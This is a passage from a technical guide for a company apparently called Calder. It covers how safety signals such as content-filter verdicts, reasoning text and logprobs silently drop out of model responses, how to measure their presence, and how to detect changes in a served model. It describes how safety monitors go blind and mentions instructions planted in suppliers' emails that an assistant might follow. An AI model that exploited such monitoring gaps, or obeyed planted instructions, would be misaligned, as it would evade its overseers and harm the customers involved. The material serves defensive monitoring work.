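A service can list its dependencies under "checks", below the overall state. Each entry can have a state, a measured value and the time of the measurement. A dependency that runs on several machines can have one entry per machine. The draft has no rule for combining these entries into the overall state. In its example, the overall state is "pass" although four of the seven measurements are "warn".

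Services may also add their own fields to each entry, and other software may ignore them. Calder could therefore publish details of its safety signals in this format without breaking existing tools, but it would have to write the program that reads them.

### A capability report for Calder

A capability report is a statement by a service of which features and safety signals it can supply at present. Calder could have its gateway produce one every 15 minutes, with separate entries for its two hosts. The times and counts here are invented:

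```json
{
  "generated": "2026-10-05T14:00:00Z",
  "window_minutes": 15,
  "hosts": {
    "host-1": {
      "responses": 296,
      "verdicts":  { "declared": true, "enabled": true,
                     "observed": 296, "verified": "2026-10-05T13:52:00Z" },
      "reasoning": { "declared": true, "enabled": true,
                     "observed": 293, "verified": "2026-10-05T13:52:00Z" },
      "logprobs":  { "declared": true, "enabled": true,
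                     "observed": 296, "verified": "2026-10-05T13:52:00Z" }
    },
    "host-2": {
      "responses": 121,
      "verdicts":  { "declared": true, "enabled": true,
                     "observed": 121, "verified": "2026-10-05T13:53:00Z" },
      "reasoning": { "declared": true, "enabled": true,
                     "observed": 120, "verified": "2026-10-05T13:53:00Z" },
      "logprobs":  { "declared": true, "enabled": true,
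                     "observed": 121, "verified": "2026-10-05T13:53:00Z" }
    }
  }
}
```

The four facts about each signal come from different places. "Declared" comes from the host's listing or documentation. "Enabled" comes from the settings that turn the signal on. Calder controls the logprobs setting, but the reasoning parser runs on the host's server, so the host has to supply that value. If it doesn't, the entry should be null, meaning unknown, because a reader couldn't distinguish a guess of "true" from a confirmed value.

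"Observed" is the number of responses in the last 15 minutes that contained the signal in usable form. The presence rate is that number divided by the total number of responses. For reasoning text from host-2, it is 120 / 121, or 99 percent.

"Verified" is the last time that a test with a known answer succeeded. The count can't reveal a broken classifier that labels everything "safe", because the presence rate is still 100 percent. Only a known-positive test would expose the fault. The verified time also shows when the signal last worked on a host that has had no traffic.

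The four facts can disagree, and the pattern helps Calder find the cause:

| Declared | Enabled | Presence rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99% | The signal is arriving |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | A fault, such as a broken parser or a gateway that drops the field |
| Yes | No | 0% | Someone has turned the signal off |
| No | Yes | 0% | The host has withdrawn the feature |
| No | Yes | 99% | The signal is arriving, but the host has made no promise to keep it |
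| Yes | Yes | No responses | Unknown until Calder sends a test request |

### Comparing two reports

Each new report can be compared by a short program with the one before it. Suppose that at 14:10 host-2 installs a new version of its server in which the reasoning parser no longer recognises the model's format, and that the 14:30 report is the first to cover a full period after the change. In it, host-1 has 290 usable reasoning texts in 293 responses, and host-2 has none in 124. The program finds the difference and writes a capability-drop event:

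```json
{
  "event": "capability_drop",
  "host": "host-2",
  "signal": "reasoning",
  "before": "120 of 121",
  "after": "0 of 124",
  "declared": true,
  "enabled": true,
  "last_verified": "2026-10-05T13:53:00Z",
  "affects": ["reasoning detector"]
}
```

The "before" figure comes from the 14:00 report, the last one with a normal count. The 14:15 report covered ten minutes before the change and five after it, so it would already have produced a smaller event, showing about 80 usable texts in 120 responses. Both "declared" and "enabled" are still true, which suggests a fault rather than a decision. Across the two hosts, the presence rate has fallen from 99 to 70 percent.

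The program should write an event when a presence rate falls by more than a set margin, when "declared" or "enabled" changes from true to false, when a verification is overdue, or when an entry disappears from the report. Alert rules should determine which events page someone.

Comparing only successive reports would miss a slow decline. With a margin of 5 points, a presence rate that fell by 3 points every 15 minutes would go from 99 percent to zero in a little over eight hours without triggering an event. Calder should also compare each report with a fixed reference, such as one from a week when staff had confirmed that every signal worked.

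### Where a capability report can mislead

A health endpoint should base its report of upstream capabilities on counts from real responses. Copying the settings is easier, but at Calder it would have shown reasoning text as available on host-2 all afternoon, because the parser was still switched on. Calder should count at the point where the reasoning detector reads its data. If the host instead counts reasoning texts as they leave its server and Calder's gateway then drops the field, the host will count 124 out of 124 while the detector receives none. The count should also exclude fields that are present but empty, like the default reasoning field of recent Claude models.

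Caching causes a different problem, because health checks can return outdated results. To reduce the load on busy systems, AWS suggests that one process test the dependencies and write the result to a file that every health check reads. If that process dies, the file still holds its last good result. Nadareishvili recommends that clients cache a health response for a stated period, which is an hour in the draft's example. If a signal disappears just after one report, and a monitor fetches that report just before the next one replaces it, the monitor could use the old copy for another hour and miss the loss for 75 minutes. At host-2's rate of traffic, about 620 responses would arrive without reasoning text in that time.

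To fix this, each report should include the time of measurement, as the draft does for individual readings, and the monitor should reject any report that is too old. For a report due every 15 minutes, Calder might set the limit at 30 minutes. The timestamp must show when the gateway counted the responses. If the software instead stamps each copy when sending it, a week-old result will look new. A missing report should also count as an event, just as Haken's program treats a server that has stopped writing to the table as unhealthy.

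When several hosts serve one model name, any single answer about the service is unreliable. After the fault at host-2, "reasoning: true" would be wrong for 30 percent of Calder's responses and "reasoning: false" would be wrong for the rest. An average can also hide the fault. If host-2 handled only 2 percent of the traffic, the combined presence rate would fall from 99 to 97 percent, which looks like noise, although 800 responses a day would have no reasoning text. The report therefore has an entry for each host. If another program needs one value for the whole service, the safest choice is the lowest presence rate among the hosts in use.

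Calder could also configure its gateway to use only hosts that supply every signal. Its detectors would keep receiving the signals they need, but fewer hosts could take over when one is overloaded, so the risk of outages would rise.

A capability report is also useful to attackers. Someone who plants instructions in suppliers' emails would benefit from knowing when the reasoning detector has nothing to read. Nadareishvili's draft warns that malicious actors could use health information to plan attacks, and that some endpoints may need to restrict who can read them. Calder's public endpoint should report only whether the assistant can take requests, and its status code should not change when a detector fails. The full report should require a login and be available only to the duty staff and the monitoring program.

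The host has a harder choice, because its customers need the report but some of them may be attackers. It could limit each customer's report to the signals that customer already receives. This would reveal little, since a customer can already notice when a field is missing from its responses. The host has good reason to keep the state of its internal monitors private, because an attacker could not easily learn it from ordinary responses.

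## How safety signals disappear from model responses

A model host can return a reply that no classifier has checked and still report the request as a success. Microsoft's Azure service does this by design. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without it and returns HTTP status 200. The only sign is an error object inside the response:

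```json
{
  "text": "generated text",
  "finish_reason": "length",
  "content_filter_results": {
    "error": {
      "code": "content_filter_error",
      "message": "The contents are not filtered"
    }
  }
}
```

The "finish_reason" field shows why the output ended. Here the reply reached its length limit, which also happens in normal operation. If the filter had run and stopped the reply, the value would be "content_filter".

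Microsoft described this behaviour in *Content filtering* in October 2024, and again in November 2025 and April 2026. The first two versions put the error under "content_filter_result", while the April 2026 version uses "content_filter_results". Microsoft advises customers to look for the error but doesn't state how often it occurs or how long the filter has to finish. In newer instructions from June 2026, Microsoft estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds but doesn't cover what happens if a check fails.

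Two users have posted real examples. One appears in *content filter*, a collection of posts on Microsoft's community forum. In January 2025 the user had set up a blocklist of terms that Azure must block, including a Cantonese expression for self-harm. Azure blocked prompts with the expression but let through a reply that contained it. In the response, the field with the singular name contained the error, and the field with the plural name was empty. A separate set of results for the prompt listed six checks, all with "filtered" set to false.

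Suppose Calder's host returned its verdicts in Azure's format and an engineer wrote this function to find flagged replies:

```python
def is_flagged(choice):
    results = choice.get("content_filter_results", {})
    return any(r.get("filtered") for r in results.values())
```

The function returns true if any result has "filtered" set to true. In Microsoft's documented example, the only entry is "error", which has no "filtered" value, so the function returns false. It also returns false for the January 2025 response, where the field is empty, and for a reply that has passed every check. Calder's application would treat all three as safe. Searching the whole response for "filtered: true" wouldn't help, because the January 2025 response contains six false values and no true ones.

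That user found the fault by testing a term that the filter had to block. The other example, from a January 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, was easier to notice. The response contained the same error, but its text was also empty, although the usage record counted 1,192 output tokens. If the text had arrived as usual, the user would have had little reason to inspect the rest of the response.

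### Four possible states

A true-or-false value can't distinguish a clean reply from an unchecked one. For each check, a program needs four states:

| State | Meaning | Evidence in an Azure response |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and clear | The classifier ran and found nothing that Calder flags | Every expected category is present, with no rating of medium or high and no detected attack |
| Checked and flagged | The classifier ran and found something | A rating of medium or high, "detected" set to true, or an error or finish reason with the value "content_filter" |
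| Not checked | The classifier did not run | An error object under either field name |
| Unknown | The response doesn't show whether the classifier ran | The field is missing, empty or unreadable, or lacks an expected category |

Neither "not checked" nor "unknown" should count as clear. "Not checked" points to a fault in the classifier service, while "unknown" could have many causes, such as a gateway that drops the field or a host that has renamed it.

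The "filtered" value records whether Azure blocked the text, which can differ from what the classifier found. Microsoft lets approved customers choose an "annotate only" mode, which returns the ratings but blocks nothing. A reply could then have a high violence rating even though "filtered" is false. Calder's content detector should therefore read the rating itself.

Moderation results can be missing without a fault, as in Microsoft's example of a successful response that passed every filter. A program that received this response couldn't tell whether the reply was clean or its results had been lost. Customers can turn on annotations, which return a rating for each category even when the text is safe. Calder would then have ratings for every clean reply and could investigate any response without them.

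The prompt and the reply need separate states. In the January 2025 case, the prompt was checked and clear, but the reply was not checked. If Calder needs one state for the whole exchange, it can use the first of these that applies to either part: "flagged", "not checked" or "unknown". If both parts are clear, it can use "clear".

An application can also miss the safety signal when it streams a reply, showing the text to the customer as the model writes it. Azure sends the finish reason with the last piece of the reply. If the connection breaks before then, the application may have shown the customer most of an answer without learning whether the filter stopped it.

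The library that a company uses to call the model can also hide a flag. According to Pydantic AI, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, its software raises an error for a filtered response by default only if the response is empty. If the provider returns partial text with the "content_filter" finish reason, the software treats the text as ordinary output. An application that relies on errors to detect filtering would miss this flag, although developers can turn on an option that raises the error in this case too.

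The states also affect how operators should calculate their metrics. Calder's content detector normally flags 80 of 40,000 exchanges a day, or 0.2 percent. If the classifiers stopped checking half the traffic, the detector would flag about 40. Dividing by all exchanges would lower the rate to 0.1 percent and wrongly suggest that customers and the assistant were behaving better. Dividing by the 20,000 checked exchanges would keep the rate at 0.2 percent, and a separate count would show the 20,000 unchecked exchanges.

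### Parameters that never reach the model

Calder's host returns logprobs only when a request includes the setting for them, so the signal disappears if anything removes that setting before the request reaches the host. According to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*, its gateway software raises an error by default when a request includes a setting that the chosen model doesn't support. If an engineer sets "drop_params" to true, the software removes the setting and sends the rest of the request.

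Dropping unsupported settings lets a company use the same code with many providers. Suppose one of Calder's hosts doesn't accept its "temperature" setting, which controls how random the token selection is. An engineer turns on "drop_params", and the errors stop. Six months later, Calder adds a third host that doesn't support logprobs and sends it a tenth of the traffic. Those 4,000 requests a day succeed but return no logprobs, so the confidence detector raises about 360 flags a day instead of 400. If "drop_params" had been off, every request to the new host would have failed, and Calder would have found the problem within minutes.

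The provider can also ignore the logprobs setting. According to *Provider Routing*, an online copy of OpenRouter's documentation, providers by default ignore any setting they don't recognise. The gateway has then forwarded the request correctly and its log records the request for logprobs, so only the response shows that the provider didn't return them.

A gateway can avoid silent losses without refusing every request that contains an unsupported setting. LangWatch, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, says its gateway translates a setting if the provider has an equivalent. If there is no equivalent and the setting only tunes the output, the gateway removes it and reports the removal. If losing the setting would change what the customer receives, the gateway refuses the request and returns an error that identifies the setting and the reason. By this rule, a request for logprobs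 should fail if the provider can't supply them, because the response would lack data the customer asked for.

### Backup hosts and backup models

A signal can also disappear when a request moves to another provider. If a request fails, OpenRouter retries it at one of the remaining providers. It tries to send requests with tools to providers that support tools, and it sends requests for long outputs only to providers that allow that length. Customers who depend on other settings, such as logprobs, need to turn on "require_parameters" to limit their requests to providers that support those settings.

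A conversation can stay with a new provider after the fault that moved it has ended. OpenRouter keeps sending a conversation to the same provider while that provider has a prompt cache, a stored copy of its earlier processing of the conversation. Suppose Calder used OpenRouter and its usual provider was overloaded for one minute. A customer who wrote in that minute could move to a provider without logprobs and stay there for the rest of the conversation.

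Companies can prevent the move by turning off fallbacks. The request then fails instead of going to another provider, according to *OpenRouter plugin*, a documentation page for Genkit, a toolkit that connects applications to models. Calder would keep its signal but lose the backup that its customers depend on when a host is busy.

Calder could instead allow only backups that return logprobs, but it might find few of them. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, each one model at one provider, and 710 responded correctly. They then repeated the request to those 710 with logprobs turned on, and 164 (23 percent) returned them.

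This percentage counts endpoints rather than traffic, so a popular endpoint has the same weight as one that nobody uses. It also depends on the form of the request, since an endpoint that refused one-token outputs would have counted as unreachable. Temporary rate limits caused many of the 103 failures. Still, a company that chose backups without checking whether they returned logprobs would have had a good chance of losing logprobs when it switched to one.

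Among the endpoints that returned logprobs, Fireworks and Azure gave them for the 5 most likely tokens, xAI for 8 and the other providers for 20. Calder's confidence detector needs only the logprob of the selected token, but a detector that measured how the model spread its probability over 20 tokens would get only 5 of them after a move to Azure.

A backup model can cause more trouble than a backup host. Nous Research distinguishes routing among hosts from switching to a different provider when the main model fails. If the backup is also a different model, all the expected signals may arrive but mean something else. Like a model update, the switch can make Calder's confidence threshold unreliable. A backup that assigns lower probabilities to its own text might trigger hundreds of extra flags. Calder should record the model name with each signal and apply a threshold only to the model it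 was set for.

### Shortened, summarised and hidden reasoning

Access to reasoning text has shrunk as providers have replaced their models. A company that moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 in 2025, and later to a more recent Claude model, would have received the full text at first, then a summary, and then, by default, an empty field, without any request failing.

Checking whether the reasoning field contains text would catch an empty field but not one that holds only a summary. For example, a supplier's email might contain an instruction to refund a stranger. The raw reasoning might include the sentence "The email says to send the refund to this card, so I'll use it," while a summary might read "Reviewing the booking and preparing the refund." The summary omits the evidence the reasoning detector is meant to find, which is that the model took the instruction from the email.

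Length can help to separate these cases. Some providers, such as OpenAI, report the number of reasoning tokens even when they withhold the text. An operator can compare that number with the length of the text it received. The figures below are invented:

| Situation | Responses with the field | Responses with text | Typical tokens received | Typical tokens reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 100% | 99% | 600 | 610 |
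| The model reasons less | 100% | 99% | 200 | 205 |
| The provider summarises | 100% | 99% | 70 | 610 |
| The provider hides the text | 100% | 0% | 0 | 610 |

If both numbers fall, the model is probably writing less, perhaps because someone chose a lower effort setting. The detector still receives everything the model wrote, though it may contain less evidence. If only the received text gets shorter, the provider is probably summarising or cutting it. The comparison is approximate because the provider and the customer may count tokens differently, but that wouldn't explain a fall from 600 to 70.

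Calder also has to decide whether a summary counts as usable. Calder built the reasoning detector for raw text, so it should count summaries as missing until it has tested the detector on them. If the detector still catches planted instructions, Calder can start counting summaries as present.

### Changes to rules and settings

API providers sometimes change which requests they accept. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to many endpoints every hour, asked for one token of output, and compared the logprobs over time to detect changes in the models. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, these requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail with an error message that gave a new minimum output of 16 tokens. OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests.

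The added cost is small. At the prices the researchers used, one query an hour cost about 14 cents a year, and paying for 16 output tokens instead of one would raise this to about $1.70. Unnoticed errors are a larger risk. A monitoring program that skips failed requests and reports "no change detected" will keep reporting that after every request has started to fail, so it should report "unknown" when it has no recent data. The researchers list the 16-token rule as an example of how a provider could obstruct monitoring, but offer no evidence that OpenAI intended this.

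*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only output tokens, partly because so few public endpoints return logprobs.

A customer can lose a signal by switching to a different version of an API. Microsoft recommends the stable version from February 2024 for production, but a preview version from April 2024 or later for detecting instructions planted in documents. An engineer who moved Calder from the preview version to the stable one, for good reasons, could lose the verdict that Calder's content detector needs for suppliers' emails.

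A safety signal can also disappear because of how the request is formatted. Azure's classifier for planted instructions examines only text that the customer has marked as a document. If someone rewrote Calder's standing instructions and left out the markers around suppliers' emails, the classifier would have no document to examine. The assistant would still read the emails and could follow any instructions planted in them.

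New software can also replace existing checks. Microsoft lets customers assign one set of filters to a model and another to an agent that uses the model, and the agent's set fully overrides the model's. In Microsoft's example, the agent's filters check for violent content only in the user's message and the final answer, so Azure doesn't scan tool calls or the data that tools return for violence. Some newer controls have no effect on agents even when a customer includes them in the agent's filters, so the settings would list a control that never runs.

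### Measuring the presence rate

A presence rate can reveal most of these losses if the operator uses the right denominator. Suppose Calder wants logprobs for 2,000 responses, but its gateway drops the setting from 600 requests before writing its log. Of the other 1,400 responses, 1,393 contain logprobs. A program that counts only requests whose log entry shows the setting will report 1,393 / 1,400, or 99.5 percent. The true rate is 1,393 / 2,000, or about 70 percent. The denominator should therefore include every completed response for which Calder's detector needs the signal, whether or not the gateway sent the setting. It should exclude requests that produced no reply, such as prompts that the filter blocked.

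Even a healthy signal will be missing now and then, so the operator needs to know how much the rate varies by chance. If each response has the same independent probability p of carrying the signal, the standard error, which measures the typical chance variation in the rate over n responses, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose 99.5 percent of responses normally contain the signal and each window has 2,000 responses, which Calder receives in an average of 72 minutes. About 10 responses in each window will normally lack the signal. If the rate falls to 98 percent, about 40 will lack it. The standard error is √(0.995 × 0.005 / 2,000), or 0.16 percentage points. The 1.5-point drop is more than nine standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

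Shorter windows give faster but noisier results. Calder's 15-minute reports average about 417 responses, with a standard error of 0.35 points. A fall to 98 percent is still more than four standard errors, so Calder could detect it within one report at a normal time of day. At night it would need to combine several reports.

A fault on a single server is harder to detect. Suppose the host has 200 servers that share the traffic equally, and one of them stops returning the signal. That server handles 10 of the 2,000 responses. The signal still appears in 99.5 percent of the other 1,990, so the overall rate falls only to 99.0 percent, with about 20 missing signals instead of 10.

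Calder could set an alarm at 20 missing signals, but a healthy system would trigger it by chance in about one window in 300, or roughly once every two weeks. The alarm would also miss the faulty server in about half of the windows. If someone had set the limit at 98 percent because anything above it "looks normal", the fault could last for months and remove the signal from about 200 of Calder's responses a day.

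Splitting the rate by server makes the fault obvious, because one server has a rate of zero. If signals went missing independently, a healthy server would have a 0.005¹⁰ chance of losing all 10, or about 1 in 10²³.

The split needs its own alarm rule, since small groups produce misleading percentages. One missing signal out of 10 gives a rate of 90 percent, and in a typical window about 10 of the 200 healthy servers will have at least one. An alarm for any server below 95 percent would therefore go off almost every time. The table shows how often healthy servers would trigger an alarm at different limits, with 20 windows a day:

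| Missing signals out of 10 that trigger the alarm | False alarms across 200 servers |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | About 200 a day |
| 3 or more | About one every 17 days |
| 4 or more | About one every 5 years |

With a limit of four, the alarm would still catch the faulty server in the first full window.

The host can calculate these rates because it knows which server answered each request. Calder usually can't see this, but it can split its own counts by route. A route is the combination of host, model, API version and settings a request used, including whether the reply was streamed. A fault that affects only streamed replies, for example, would show up as a low rate on the routes that use streaming.

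Calder can also group responses by conversation. With "sticky" routing, the missing signals from a faulty server will cluster in a few conversations. If signals went missing independently, the chance that all four replies in a four-reply conversation would lack them would be 0.005⁴, less than one in a billion. Even one such conversation would therefore give Calder a reason to ask its host about that server, long before the overall rate looked unusual.

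Missing signals often cluster for ordinary reasons. A slow classifier may time out on many replies during one busy minute, so the losses are not independent and the rate varies more than the formula predicts. Calder should compare the calculated standard error with the actual variation over several weeks in which staff had confirmed that every signal worked. If the rate normally varied by 0.4 percentage points between windows instead of the calculated 0.16, a fall from 99.5 to 99.0 percent would be unremarkable, but a fall to 98 percent would still deserve an alert.

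## Detecting that the served model has changed

A response can contain every expected safety signal and still come from a model that has changed since Calder last tested it. The host may have made a mistake, installed a cheaper version or fixed a security hole, and the model name in the response can stay the same. Even a company that runs its own servers can struggle to notice a change. When Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025, Anthropic started fixing the earliest fault 30 days after it began.

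### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Engineers had configured these servers for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once, but the misrouted requests were short. At first the fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load balancing change unintentionally sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

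About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Because routing was "sticky", some of them got one bad answer after another while other users noticed nothing. Misrouting was rare on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix took until 18 September to reach every platform.

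The next fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an answer in English might contain the Thai word for "hello", or a piece of code might have an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic posted a notice about Opus 4.1 at the time, and the programmer Simon Willison calculated from it that the problem had lasted 56.5 hours.

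The third fault was in token selection, and it was the hardest to find. Claude computes probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the TPU, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. The 16-bit format rounds 0.4510 and 0.4515 to the same value, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens as the most likely, and the server sometimes dropped the most likely token. In the earlier example, "Your refund will arrive within" continued with "five" 60 percent of the time and "seven" 25 percent of the time. If "five" were dropped, the server would choose "seven" in 62.5 percent of replies.

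Anthropic had noticed a form of this problem in December 2024 and installed a workaround. On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), its engineers rewrote the selection code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

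Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5, and users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. Engineers couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. They also replaced the approximate calculation with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### Why the usual checks missed them

Anthropic mainly blames its evaluations. They were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a strange token in the middle of an answer may not make the answer wrong. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent on a 500-question benchmark, and misrouting lowers the chance of a correct answer to 60 percent. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, but the standard error is 1.8 points. Even if 16 percent are misrouted, the score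 falls by only 3.2 points, which is less than twice the standard error. The benchmark would need about 250,000 questions for a fall of 0.16 points to be twice the standard error.

Spot checks have the same weakness. If an engineer had tried 50 prompts while 0.8 percent of requests were being sent to the wrong servers, there would have been a 67 percent chance that none of the 50 was misrouted. With the compiler fault, the same prompt could fail once and work on the next attempt.

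The postmortem doesn't explain what the canary releases showed, but a canary can reveal only what its metrics measure, and these metrics were too insensitive. A later change to load balancing, seemingly unrelated to answer quality, also increased the misrouting. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that change. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random rather than like the result of any one release.

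Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because engineers needed to see failing conversations to reproduce the faults. Anthropic promised tools for investigating the feedback that users choose to send and asked users to send more, but it did not propose loosening the controls.

It also built evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Continuous evaluation matters most for the misrouting, because a benchmark sent straight to a correctly configured server bypasses the faulty routing.

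Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of customer notices, describes the misrouting in an entry of 9 September, 35 days after it began. Companies can respond much faster to faults that produce errors. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the company posted a fix for a rise in failed requests six minutes after its first notice.

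### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which came out on 23 April, traces them to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
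- On 26 March it tried to save computation by deleting old reasoning from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations then included one with a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

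Some of the gaps of 2025 recurred. The early complaints again looked like normal variation, and neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect again looked inconsistent. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday staff use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and a change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions where staff might have noticed it.

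The 2025 faults, however, were accidents on the servers, while the lower effort setting and the word limits were deliberate trade-offs that turned out badly. The API and the servers behind it were unaffected in 2026, so a test of the served model would have correctly found no change. Anthropic's remedy was to have more staff use the exact public version, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the standing instructions, and release risky changes more gradually. Fortune (2026) reported that, by the time Anthropic published its explanation, several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

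### Random variation between identical requests

An outsider might check whether a model has changed by sending it the same request every day and comparing the replies, but random token selection makes the replies differ even when the model is the same. Comparing logprobs avoids this problem because the server calculates them before it selects a token. However, logprobs also vary when the model hasn't changed.

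Rounding is part of the reason an unchanged model can return different results for the same request. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the computer works from left to right, and to 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. An inference server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change how it divides the arithmetic. The next request may also reach a different chip with different software. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average. An alarm triggered by any difference would therefore go off constantly, so a useful test has to check whether the difference between two periods is larger than the variation within them.

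### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues' test, logprob tracking, sends their one-letter prompt N times in each of two periods and records the logprobs of the most likely first tokens. If a token is missing from one response's list, the test gives it the lowest logprob in that list, since its real value can't be higher. For each of the m tokens that appear anywhere, let a be its average logprob in the first period and b its average in the second. The statistic is the average distance between them:

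S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m

Suppose Calder sends "x" to its host four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and only two tokens appear in the lists. The logprobs here are invented:

| Request | "The" | "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Monday 2 | −0.52 | −1.17 |
| Monday 3 | −0.49 | −1.21 |
| Monday 4 | −0.51 | −1.18 |
| **Monday average** | **−0.505** | **−1.190** |
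| Tuesday 1 | −0.56 | −1.09 |
| Tuesday 2 | −0.54 | −1.12 |
| Tuesday 3 | −0.57 | −1.10 |
| Tuesday 4 | −0.55 | −1.13 |
| **Tuesday average** | **−0.555** | **−1.110** |

The averages differ by 0.050 for "The" and 0.080 for "I", so S is 0.065. To judge whether that is large, Calder can use a permutation test. If nothing changed overnight, the day labels are arbitrary, and splitting the eight responses into any other two groups of four should give a similar S. Swapping the first response of each day, for example, lowers S to 0.0225.

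There are 70 ways to divide the responses. Only the real division and the same division with the two days' labels swapped give an S of 0.065 or more. The p-value is the share of divisions with an S at least as large as the observed one, so here it is 2/70, or 2.9 percent. With more samples, there are too many divisions to try them all, so a program tries a random selection.

A limit of 5 percent is common for a single test, and Calder's result would pass it. It is a bad limit for a test that runs every hour, because an unchanged model would set off about 438 false alarms a year.

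### How the test compares with others

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered copies of each. They trained some copies on a few extra conversations, deleted some parameters in others, and added random noise to still others. They then ran each detection method many times on altered and unaltered models.

The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test of an altered model gives a larger statistic than a randomly chosen test of an unaltered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

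| Method | Requests | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | One letter, with one token of output | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, with 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The algebra test compares how often each model gets each question right. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, checks whether two endpoints have the same distribution of replies to each prompt. It compares replies token by token. Suppose two replies from the same endpoint, old or new, agree at 60 percent of positions on average, but an old and a new reply agree at only 50 percent. In simplified form, the statistic is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the two endpoints had the same distribution, it would be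 close to zero.

The accuracy intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap a good deal, so either method could be the more accurate one. The difference in cost is clear, and it matters because people stop running tests that cost too much. DailyBench, which set out to run a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Logprob tracking was also much better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about a thousandth of a model's parameters, while the algebra questions needed a sixteenth of them to be deleted and model equality testing needed half. Every method struggled to detect LoRA, a kind of extra training that takes little compute and changes the model very little. The altered models were all small, and the researchers simulated the variation of a busy server by mixing in other people's prompts, so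 a large commercial service could be noisier than their test. Each comparison used ten samples from each side, which means Calder would need ten hours to collect ten new samples if it sent one request an hour.

### The field study

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 public endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, comparing the latest 24 samples with the previous 24. They had no ground truth about which endpoints had really changed, so they chose a strict threshold to limit false alarms. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. Calder's invented change of 0.065 would have been far below the threshold.

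The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the researchers may have counted the same event twice. All but three involved open-weight models, which a customer can compare with the published original and might expect the host to serve unaltered. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints, but with this threshold that rules out only large shifts.

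The researchers had written to some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases are therefore unconfirmed. The threshold was so strict that the real number of changes was probably higher, unless many of the 37 were false alarms.

### Border Inputs

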